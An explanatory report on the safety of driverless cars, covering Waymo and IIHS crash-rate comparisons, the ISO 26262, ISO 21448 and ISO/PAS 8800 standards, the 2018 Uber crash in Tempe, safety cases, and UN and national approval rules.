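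The human benchmark comes from police and mileage records for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of such crashes that go unreported. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
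|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals in the last column are simple Poisson calculations that account for chance in Waymo's own crash counts (3, 183 and 80) but not for uncertainty in the human benchmark. The reduction varies by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 predicted.

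*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, covering 50 million Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. Driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, whereas human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read 736 reports from several companies and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

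By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95 per cent interval 0.25 to 0.40), and 0.19 times for crashes with non-fatal injuries (0.11 to 0.32). Waymo cars rarely ran into the back of another vehicle. They were hit from behind at a 40 per cent lower rate than human drivers, though the interval for that difference just includes zero.

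The record on deaths is much less informative. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would average 1.1 in 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet only as safe as those drivers would also have had none about a third of the time. Waymo has since driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. It does not report deaths separately, and says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison.

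These results apply only to Waymo. Most other operators do not publish their mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues found 41 comparable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, but could not calculate a crash rate without its mileage. They want regulators to require every operator to report mileage.

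### Criticisms of the comparison

A common objection, made in the headline of Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026), is that the average human driver is too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average does not make a driverless car "safe", since the average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect of replacing the drivers now on the road. In other research, Waymo's benchmark is a sober driver who is always watching the hazard, but the company cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

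Insurance data provide a somewhat tougher benchmark: human drivers in recent cars with modern driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than these drivers over 25.3 million miles. The insurer Swiss Re did that research with Waymo.

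The results are more uncertain than the intervals suggest because they depend on the choice of local benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo's benchmark includes the allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars work. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area and includes only crashes that the police recorded. Waymo's weighting is probably fairer to a taxi fleet, but it makes the result depend on a statistical adjustment. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 47 per cent below even the IIHS benchmark, a comparison unfavourable to Waymo.

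The allowance for unreported crashes matters less. Without it, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Teoh and colleagues avoided the allowance, but their method relied on subjective judgements of brief and sometimes redacted reports. They counted doubtful cases as crashes to be cautious.

Another criticism is that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people can be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a car with nobody in it. Empty cars probably explain part of the reduction in injuries. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes.

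Waymo also combines the results of many software versions, so its record doesn't fully meet the formula's assumption of an unchanged system. The company says that splitting the data would leave too few crashes for reliable comparisons, and that recent miles make up most of the total. It relies on a safety case, not the fleet record, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo uses the fleet record to check whether earlier decisions were sound.

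### Scores on public datasets

Developers often test perception models on public datasets, such as collections of labelled street scenes. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they do not measure how often a model fails in service.

The size of a test set limits how low an error rate it can demonstrate. Even a perfect score on 100,000 independent images would show only that the model makes fewer than about 3 errors per 100,000 images. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 100,000 images in less than three hours, so a model with that score could still make about one error an hour.

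The images also don't meet Littlewood and Strigini's requirement that tests match real use. People who assemble a dataset may look for variety or interesting scenes, and they don't know where a particular car will drive. A developer can adjust for a known difference, such as too many daytime images, but not for conditions that nobody recorded.

An average score also doesn't distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones. Missing a distant pedestrian in one frame may not matter, because the car's tracking software can fill the gap, but missing a nearby pedestrian for two seconds could be fatal. If the score is based on the number of missed frames, a model with twenty scattered misses could score the same as one that misses the same pedestrian in twenty consecutive frames.

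Finally, developers use public datasets repeatedly to choose between designs. The dataset then works like validation data, and the best score tends to be too high, as with the twenty vial-inspection models described earlier. Some of the images may also be in the training data. A medicine factory can avoid much of both problems by setting aside fresh vials from its own production line for testing.

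## Standards for AI components in road vehicles

A car can injure someone because a part has failed, for example when a broken wire stops the brakes from responding. It can also injure someone while every part works as designed, for example when low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera. The car industry has a separate standard for each case. ISO 26262, the source of the ASIL grades, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, including those from predictable misuse. ISO/PAS 8800, the AI specification of December 2024, adapts both standards to learned components.

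ISO 26262 needs this help because it assumes that the description of what the car should do is safe, and covers only departures from that description. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) makes this point in its account of how BMW developed a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. For example, if nobody wrote that the car should slow down for potholes, hitting one at full speed is not a malfunction. The standard also expects engineers to resolve every error they find. They can do this with software bugs, but a perception system will always miss a few pedestrians, however much its developers improve it.

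While a driver is supervising, the two older standards divide the work fairly clearly, as Werling and colleagues show with a lane-keeping system. A violent swerve would be uncontrollable even with both hands on the wheel, so ISO 26262 calls for an ASIL D safeguard. A simple limit on the steering force is enough, and it needs no perception. The driver can correct a gentle drift out of the lane, so this failure usually falls below the ASIL grades. Under ISO 21448, the maker might accept one such failure per 1,000 hours, a rate that road tests can demonstrate. This division no longer works at Level 3 of driving automation, where the driver may look away from the road until the car signals for them to take over, and much more then depends on the learned components.

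### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

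| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
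| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian when the car was more than 100 metres away, and the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. But each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was walking across the road. When the classification stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that she would follow the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crossing only while it continually classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

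Uber had also limited how the car could respond. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, without alerting the human operator, so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators it added the delay because it was worried about false alarms. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 miles an hour, braking within the limits could no longer prevent a collision. For such cases, the design called for an audible alert and a gradual slowdown, not maximum braking to reduce the force of the impact.

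A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have left the car just enough room to stop. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was then about 47 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding its limits.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. The investigators did not apply ISO 21448, which was published four years after the crash, but the case fits that standard's definition of a hazard well. The software did what its designers had built it to do, which would be a malfunction under ISO 26262 only if it violated a requirement. Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the object's classification changes, and brakes as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid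 a collision.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian on a crossing in daylight, whom the car detects in tests | Low sun, in which tests show that the camera misses pedestrians |
| **Unknown** | An untested scene that the car would handle well | An untested scene that the car would handle badly |

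Developers try to reduce the number of unsafe scenarios, both known and unknown. They look for unknown ones by analysing what could confuse each sensor, varying conditions in simulation and driving on public roads. Once they find an unsafe scenario, they can make it safe by adding a sensor, retraining the model or not allowing the system to operate in those conditions, and then test the car again. They stop when the remaining risk meets a criterion they set beforehand, such as causing no more harm than a competent human driver.

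Developers can measure the risk from a known unsafe scenario by multiplying how often it occurs by how often the car fails in it. They can't measure either rate for a scenario that nobody has thought of. Representative driving shows how often surprises occur, but the same rate can come from a few hidden weaknesses or from many. Suppose one car has a single hidden weakness that causes a dangerous event every 100,000 km. Another has 1,000 different weaknesses, each of which causes one every 100 million km. A test of a million kilometres would produce about ten dangerous events for either car. One repair would remove the risk in the first car. The second car's events would probably have ten different causes, and repairing all ten would remove only 1 per cent of the risk.

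A statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate uses this difference. It estimates the share of future events that will have a new cause as the share of past events whose cause has appeared only once. That gives zero for the first car and about 100 per cent for the second. The estimate helps only if engineers can tell when two events have the same cause, and if the test roads resemble the roads customers will drive on.

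ISO 21448 can also apply to components that ISO 26262 leaves ungraded. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses driver-assistance software that decides whether a car is on a motorway and may therefore offer hands-off driving. If the software mistakes a road beside the motorway for the motorway, drivers may let go of the wheel where they need to steer. The paper rates this hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which add up to 6, too low for an ASIL grade. Under ISO 21448, engineers must still assess the remaining risk, even though the situation is rare, because someone could be hurt and the driver might not prevent it. Since the software is a learned component, they should also turn to ISO/PAS 8800.

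### ISO/PAS 8800 applied to a pedestrian detector

ISO/PAS 8800 contains 49 mandatory requirements for companies that claim to follow it, according to *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026). The requirements cover the life cycle from the safety plan to the model's retirement. ISO/PAS 8800 excludes hazard analysis because engineers do that for the whole vehicle under the older standards.

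For example, one requirement from Werling and colleagues is that the car must detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with a distance error of at most 1 metre. The figures below are illustrative unless a source is given.

Engineers first set safety requirements for the learned component, in this example a pedestrian detector. A car at 80 km/h that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 46 metres to stop, so detecting a pedestrian at 50 metres leaves a small margin. Since no detector succeeds every time, the engineers also need a permitted failure rate. Suppose the maker accepts one collision with an undetected pedestrian per billion kilometres, and a pedestrian appears in the car's path every 10,000 km. The detector may then miss one pedestrian in 100,000. Reporting the pedestrian too late, or more than a metre from the true position, counts as a miss. The engineers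 must also limit false alarms, because otherwise a detector that reported pedestrians everywhere would meet the requirements.

Next, developers choose the technology and architecture. A single camera and network would have to miss no more than one pedestrian in 100,000 encounters. Werling and colleagues describe an alternative in which the car brakes if at least two of three sensors (a camera, a radar and a laser scanner) detect a pedestrian. In their example, one sensor missed no pedestrians in 1,000 encounters, another missed one and the third missed two. If the sensors fail independently, the combined system has an estimated chance of about 1 in 90,000 of missing a pedestrian. Supporting the same estimate by testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss.

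Suppose the engineers allow each sensor to miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the sensors failed independently, the car would miss about three in a million, less than a third of the allowance. The rest has to cover conditions such as heavy rain, which can make two sensors miss the same pedestrian. If that happened with even one pedestrian in 100,000, it would use up the entire allowance.

The engineers derive the data requirements from the camera network's own requirement, starting with the operational design domain, the conditions in which the maker intends the system to work. Three kinds of light, three kinds of weather, four kinds of pedestrian (adults, children, wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles) and two locations (at a crossing or elsewhere) give 72 combinations. The labels must record each pedestrian's distance to within perhaps 10 centimetres, because a label that is wrong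 by 2 metres can't be used to check a 1-metre requirement. The test encounters should come from different days and places than the training data.

ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for a safety analysis of the dataset, which might reveal, for example, that labellers had marked people pushing bicycles as cyclists. Abbaspour and colleagues stress that the developer must link each safety requirement to its data requirements in both directions. These links restore some of the traceability that trained networks lack, although they connect requirements to data instead of to the network's weights.

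Verification then tests whether the network meets its requirement. By the zero-failure formula, 3,000 independent encounters without a miss would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the network misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. If there is one miss, the team needs about 4,750 encounters. But 3,000 encounters spread evenly over 72 combinations leave only about 42 for each. Even with no misses, 42 encounters would show only that the network misses fewer than 7 per cent of pedestrians in that combination, such as children crossing the road away from a crossing at dusk in the rain. Demonstrating one in 1,000 for every combination would take 216,000 encounters. The engineers have to decide which combinations need a separate test, and whether simulated images are realistic enough to fill the gaps.

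Developers analyse the causes of any misses. If most involve people in dark clothing, they might add a data requirement and retrain the network. After integration, validation checks whether the requirements make the whole vehicle safe.

Throughout this work the developer maintains an assurance argument, a form of safety case. In this example, its least certain parts may have little to do with the test score. The argument depends on pedestrians appearing every 10,000 km and on the sensors failing almost independently. The developer must also justify confidence in the software tools used for training. If a reviewer finds a gap, the team returns to an earlier step.

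Monitoring after release tests those assumptions. If pedestrians appear in the car's path every 2,000 km, the expected number of collisions is five times as high, even though the detector has not changed. The maker then has to reduce the risk, and any modified model needs fresh approval before it goes into cars.

### What the documents leave open

ISO/PAS 8800 gives principles for building a safety argument for each project, but no permitted miss rate or minimum number of test encounters. In the introduction, ISO explains that AI has too many uses in cars, and is changing too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Two carmakers could therefore choose very different miss rates and both claim to follow the specification.

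The thresholds that Abbaspour and colleagues set for their motorway detector, as a proof of concept, show how difficult this freedom can be to use. The detector must be right at least 99 per cent of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It produces at least five confidence scores a second. If each score counts as a classification, 99 per cent accuracy permits 1,800 errors in ten hours, far more than the second limit allows. Their example of a vehicle-level target is one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, the second limit allows one false classification per 1,000 km, so the design meets the target only if no more than one in 1,000 of these errors leads to an undesired event. The engineers have to find that proportion by testing and tighten the thresholds if it is too high.

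For cars at Level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests converting the acceptable risk for the vehicle into performance targets for its components. Werling and colleagues consider its main weakness to be that it "stays vague on how to accomplish that". ISO/PAS 8800 does not fill this gap, because it assumes that someone has already done the conversion. BMW estimated the uncertainty in each sensor and in the traffic around the car, then ran large numbers of simulated scenarios to calculate the overall risk. Regulators approved its system, so the gap can be filled, at least for slow motorway traffic, which has far fewer kinds of scenario to model than city streets.

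The specification also contains little about particular kinds of model. ISO states that it covers the principles of established machine learning without focusing on the details of methods such as deep neural networks. This matters especially for end-to-end driving networks, which turn camera images directly into steering and braking. Such a network may have no separate pedestrian detector, so engineers have no component to apply the 50-metre requirement to. Some of these networks also output a list of detected pedestrians, but the braking may not depend on it. Engineers can still test whether the whole car stops, but they can no longer reduce the amount of testing by testing three sensors separately.

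Language models in vehicles raise further problems, and *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) found the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour matches human intentions. A carmaker that buys a language model also depends on the provider for evidence about how the model was trained.

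### Early use and a full standard

Few applications have been published so far. BMW's framework builds on ISO/PAS 8800, and *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applied it to a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge. That study did not need ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors and does not interpret the car's surroundings.

Several companies have obtained certificates from private testing firms. SGS's *Geely Auto Awarded First Global ISO/PAS 8800:2024 AI Safety Certification* (2025) announced that SGS-TÜV Saar had certified the Chinese carmaker's safety process in August 2025. A year later, TÜV Rheinland certified the management processes of a development centre at Dongfeng, another Chinese carmaker (TÜV Rheinland, 2026). Both certificates cover how a company works, but a sound process can still produce a detector that misses too many pedestrians. *Synopsys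 Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (Cox, 2026) reports that the chip-design firm Synopsys received the first certificate for a product in May 2026.

Practice seems to lag behind the standards. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed twelve practitioners and researchers, and later six more to evaluate their proposals. Some knew the specification, but companies mostly had no formal procedures for following it. Interviewees said that standards that expect work to proceed in sequence are hard to apply when teams update software continuously. One said of a demanding analysis in ISO 26262 that "nobody does that", although everyone claims to comply. Eighteen interviews cannot establish how common this is, but they are a reason not to rely solely on a company's own claim of conformity.

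Companies may also be waiting for the rules to stop changing. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two parts of a full international standard that is meant to follow the specification. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) is meant to define the terms and concepts, and *Part 2* (2026) to set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts could add detailed requirements for specific methods, including machine learning.

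DIN lists two supporting reports as in preparation since June 2026. *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) should provide worked examples. *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) deals with measurement, where developers now have the least guidance.

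## The safety case and the approval of driverless vehicles

Under ISO/PAS 8800, each carmaker decides how many pedestrians its detector may miss. An authority that approves the finished car therefore has to judge both the maker's choice and the evidence behind it. One option is a fixed test that every car must pass. The United Nations (UN) took that approach in 2020 for its first rule on self-driving, which covered lane keeping on motorways. The other is to have the maker argue in a safety case that the car is safe enough, and then examine that argument. The UN's rules of June 2026, which cover driverless vehicles in general, rely mainly on safety cases.

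### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim in a safety case is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. The argument is the reasoning from several narrow claims, taken together, to a broader one. Evidence such as test results supports the narrowest claims, and the assumptions are whatever the maker takes as given. The table uses invented figures to show part of a safety case for one manoeuvre, a left turn across oncoming traffic in a country that drives on the right.

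| Part | Left turn across oncoming traffic |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car clears the junction before any oncoming vehicle reaches it. |
| Argument | The turn takes 5 seconds, and the car waits for a gap of at least 7. A vehicle at 70 km/h covers 136 metres in 7 seconds. The car is therefore safe if it detects every vehicle within 136 metres and measures its speed correctly. |
| Evidence | Track tests of detection at 140 metres, timed turns on public roads, and simulated turns in varied traffic |
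| Assumptions | Nobody drives faster than 70 km/h where the limit is 50, and nothing blocks the car's view. |

A good reviewer would probably start with the assumptions. Suppose a motorcycle travelling at 90 km/h is 136 metres away, just beyond the sensor's range, when the car sets off. It arrives after 5.4 seconds and misses the car by less than half a second. At 100 km/h it arrives after 4.9 seconds, before the car is clear. The maker could measure how often anyone rides that fast at the junction, fit a longer-range sensor, or keep the car away. A bus waiting to turn the other way can also hide the oncoming lane completely. Tests on an open track don't show how the car handles a blocked view, so the maker needs a further claim that the car recognises one and waits.

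Such assumptions often hold in one place but not in another. The *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the British vehicle-testing firm HORIBA MIRA, therefore argues that developers should do much of the full-system testing on the route where the vehicle will run. In its example, tests done only in Greenwich and Coventry would not justify approval for a route in Milton Keynes.

A claim can also fail long after the design is finished, for instance if a workshop refits a sensor at the wrong angle. In 2019 MISRA, an industry group that writes guidelines for vehicle software, published advice on safety arguments that dealt only with ISO 26262. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) extends that advice to automated vehicles and covers manufacture, operation, maintenance and decommissioning as well as development.

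### What UL 4600 adds

A safety case can be logical and still omit a hazard that nobody in the company thought of. To address this, UL 4600, a standard for driverless products that the American standards body UL first published in 2020, provides long lists of topics that a safety case should cover. Many come from known hazards and from earlier developers' mistakes.

UL 4600 sorts its topics into four grades. A maker has to address every "mandatory" topic. It can leave out a "required" topic only if the topic cannot apply to the design, as with laser-scanner faults in a car that has no laser scanner. It must give a reason for skipping a "highly recommended" topic, and may ignore a "recommended" one. The standard does not set a maximum miss rate, a test course or a number of test miles. An independent assessor checks whether the safety case covers the topics and whether the evidence supports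 the claims.

UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the product is in use. An indicator for the left turn might be the share of oncoming vehicles that exceed 70 km/h. If the safety case allows for one in 10,000 and the cars record one in 1,000, part of the argument has failed, and the maker can act before a crash.

### The two UN instruments

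On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the body that writes the UN Regulations, adopted two instruments on automated driving with nearly the same technical content. They apply to vehicles that do all the driving within the conditions they are designed for (their operational design domain), whether a person must be ready to take over (Level 3) or not. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the legal differences, which come from the two treaties under which the instruments were adopted.

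| | UN Regulation 185 | Global technical regulation 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Members include | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | Binds the countries that apply it, which also recognise each other's approvals | Serves as a template, which each country may put into its own law |
| Status in early December 2026 | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 | Established on 24 June 2026 |

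Twelve parties, including the United States, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and Russia, voted for the global technical regulation. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the minutes in *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects UN vehicle documents. Each member should now begin its own process for adopting some or all of the text. A country that decides it cannot do so sends the forum a written explanation, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes.

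UN Regulation 185 is not yet in force, so no authority can have approved a vehicle under it. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. If more than a fifth of them do, the regulation fails; otherwise it takes effect at the end of that period. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier expected date, about a month after the vote.

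### What an authority examines

The general requirement is that the vehicle must be free of unreasonable risk and drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The most detailed public commentary comes from the American carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which went through the January draft of the global technical regulation for NHTSA. In outline, the assessment has four parts:

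1. Auditors check the maker's safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and reducing risks, controlling its suppliers and learning from incidents. They examine the company here, not the car.
2. Assessors check whether the maker's simulations, test tracks and road trials can produce trustworthy results.
3. They read the safety case. It describes the system and its operational design domain, explains how the design controls risk (including what the car does when a part fails), and sets out claims, arguments and evidence. An independent reviewer must already have examined it.
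4. They can run confirmatory tests of their own. In the January draft of the global technical regulation, each country decides whether to do this.

The maker has to use all three kinds of testing because each has a different weakness. A simulator can run a million dangerous cut-ins, but they are only as realistic as its programmers made them. Track tests involve real brakes and real weather, but engineers have to stage every event. Public roads produce unplanned events, but dangerous ones are rare. If a car crashes during road tests by the maker or the authority, draft UN guidance calls for an analysis of the root cause. If the driving system contributed to the crash, the maker must show what it changed before it can get approval. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) has summaries of the guidance papers.

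Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (minutes in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Much will therefore depend on how individual assessors work. In a September 2026 paper, the United Kingdom found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching instructions for assessing them, and that some instructions match no requirement (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A workshop on putting the rules into practice first met in October.

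### When a simulation counts as evidence

A simulated test is useful only if the real car would behave the same way. Engineers first check that the simulator solves its equations correctly. They then recreate a set of track tests in the simulator and compare the results.

Suppose engineers recreate thirty real emergency stops in simulation. On average, the simulated car stops 0.3 metres further from the obstacle than the real car did, and the difference varies between tests with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. If a new simulated stop ends 0.5 metres from the obstacle, the best estimate of the real gap is 0.2 metres. If the differences follow a normal distribution, there is about a 30 per cent chance that the real car would have hit the obstacle. The engineers could count only simulated gaps of at least 1.1 metres as passes, which would reduce that chance to at most about 2 per cent.

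This comparison supports the simulator only for similar stops. If all thirty were on dry asphalt, they provide no evidence about braking on ice. They also provide little evidence about the camera. A simulator can model braking almost perfectly and still draw pedestrians with edges that are a little too sharp, which may make them easier for a learned detector to recognise than real ones. Developers can check for this by running the detector on matching real and simulated scenes and comparing its errors. The text adopted in June includes a late amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that requires makers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations.

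The carmakers' association accepted the principle but thought the January draft went too far, because it required documents on the qualifications of individual staff who work on the simulation. It also complained that the draft never defined "sufficient" validation, so a maker could not know when it had tested enough. The two complaints conflict to some extent, because the association wanted less detail about process and more about the result.

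### How makers and assessors choose scenarios

The safety case has to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations. The draft guidance suggests judging coverage by the operating environment, the driving skills the car needs, the types of scenario, and the traffic rules, and says that none of these is enough on its own. For example, a carmaker could test a left turn in every kind of weather and never include an oncoming cyclist.

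It is hard to know what counts as foreseeable. An annex to the UN rules lists the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. In May 2026 a group called Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the decision.

For confirmatory tests, assessors can draw on the maker's claims and choose conditions inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it. An assessor who had read the left-turn argument might send a motorcycle towards the junction at 75 km/h, just above the assumed maximum. Such tests are harder to prepare for than published ones, but they are less fair in that two makers may face tests of different difficulty.

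### Regulation 157 and the modelled driver

UN Regulation 157, adopted in June 2020, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, originally at up to 60 km/h. It too requires an audit of the maker's safety management, but it also has pass/fail tests. In one of them, a slower car cuts in from the next lane. The system must avoid a collision if a competent and careful driver could have avoided it, and guidance in an annex defines that driver with numbers:

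- The driver perceives a cut-in once the other car has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
- The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
- The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, which is about 7.6 m/s².

Take a car travelling at 60 km/h when another cuts in at 30 km/h. The gap between them closes at 8.3 metres per second. During the 1.15 seconds before braking starts, it shrinks by 9.6 metres. It shrinks by a further 4.5 metres while the braking builds up, and by 2.4 metres more before the two speeds match. The modelled driver therefore needs a gap of about 16.5 metres at the moment of perception. (The model permits slightly harder braking once the other car is fully in front, which this calculation leaves out.)

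If the gap is 20 metres, the modelled driver avoids the other car by 3.5 metres, so a system that hits it fails the test. If the gap is 12 metres, the modelled driver would crash too, and the regulation does not require the system to do better.

The main text of Regulation 157 contains a simpler rule for the same manoeuvre. It applies when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, provided that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The system must avoid a collision if the time left before impact, at the current closing speed, is more than

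v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second and 6 m/s² is the assumed braking. In this example the limit is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. That is much shorter than 16.5 metres mainly because the rule measures the gap later, when the other car is already entering the lane.

Any authority that repeats these calculations will get the same answer, which is the main advantage of a fixed test. But the modelled driver is careful only in a narrow sense, because the model leaves out anticipation. If a car in the next lane is closing fast on a lorry and will probably pull out, many good drivers would ease off before it started to move over. In 2022 an amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added an alternative model in which the driver begins to slow earlier and more gently.

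City driving would need many such models. One formula can cover a cut-in because the right response is nearly always to brake. At a left turn, however, the car might wait, edge forward, go, or stop halfway, and the best choice depends on what other people do next.

### The American route

Self-certification applies to driverless vehicles too. If a driverless taxi still has a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, its maker can certify it under the existing federal standards, which do not cover the software that drives it. Certification is harder if the maker removes the steering wheel, because many of the standards assume a human driver. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) reviews 81 standards to find out how they apply to such designs.

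Until NHTSA changes the standards, the maker of an unconventional vehicle needs an exemption. The ordinary kind covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year for each maker. In 2025 the agency also extended its exemption programme for imported research and demonstration vehicles to those built in the United States. The first company to benefit was Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary whose taxis have no steering wheel or pedals. Exemptions therefore involve some federal review before use, but this review is triggered by missing equipment, not by the learned components, so a conventional car with the same software would not need an exemption.

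Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. In 2026 it sought to renew the requirement for three years in a shorter form that focuses on the information most critical to safety.

US states decide who may operate driverless vehicles on their roads. In California, one agency issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial use, and another licenses companies to carry paying passengers. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023. Texas had much lighter rules, but a 2025 law required commercial driverless operators to obtain state authorisation.

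Federal plans have moved slowly. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary national programme in which independent assessors would review participating companies' safety cases and safety management. No federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House in February 2026, would require a safety case and raise the limit on exemptions to 90,000 vehicles a year. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, plans to add a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027.

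American law makes it difficult to copy the UN approach. Federal vehicle standards must be objective and must concern the vehicle's performance, and a duty to write a convincing argument meets neither condition. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation nevertheless supported the global technical regulation and suggested that NHTSA could require safety cases under its separate powers over documents and record-keeping, then audit them. The association opposed any review before sale, which it described as type approval under another name and beyond NHTSA's present authority. Under its plan, NHTSA might discover a weak safety case only after the cars were in use.

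### Great Britain and China

Great Britain is adding its own authorisation step to type approval under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Before authorising a type-approved vehicle, the transport secretary must be satisfied that it can drive itself "safely and legally". A regulator then monitors it in use. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the principles for authorisation, proposes the same standard as the UN rules, that of a careful and competent human driver. When an earlier government proposed that standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it. Some critics wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

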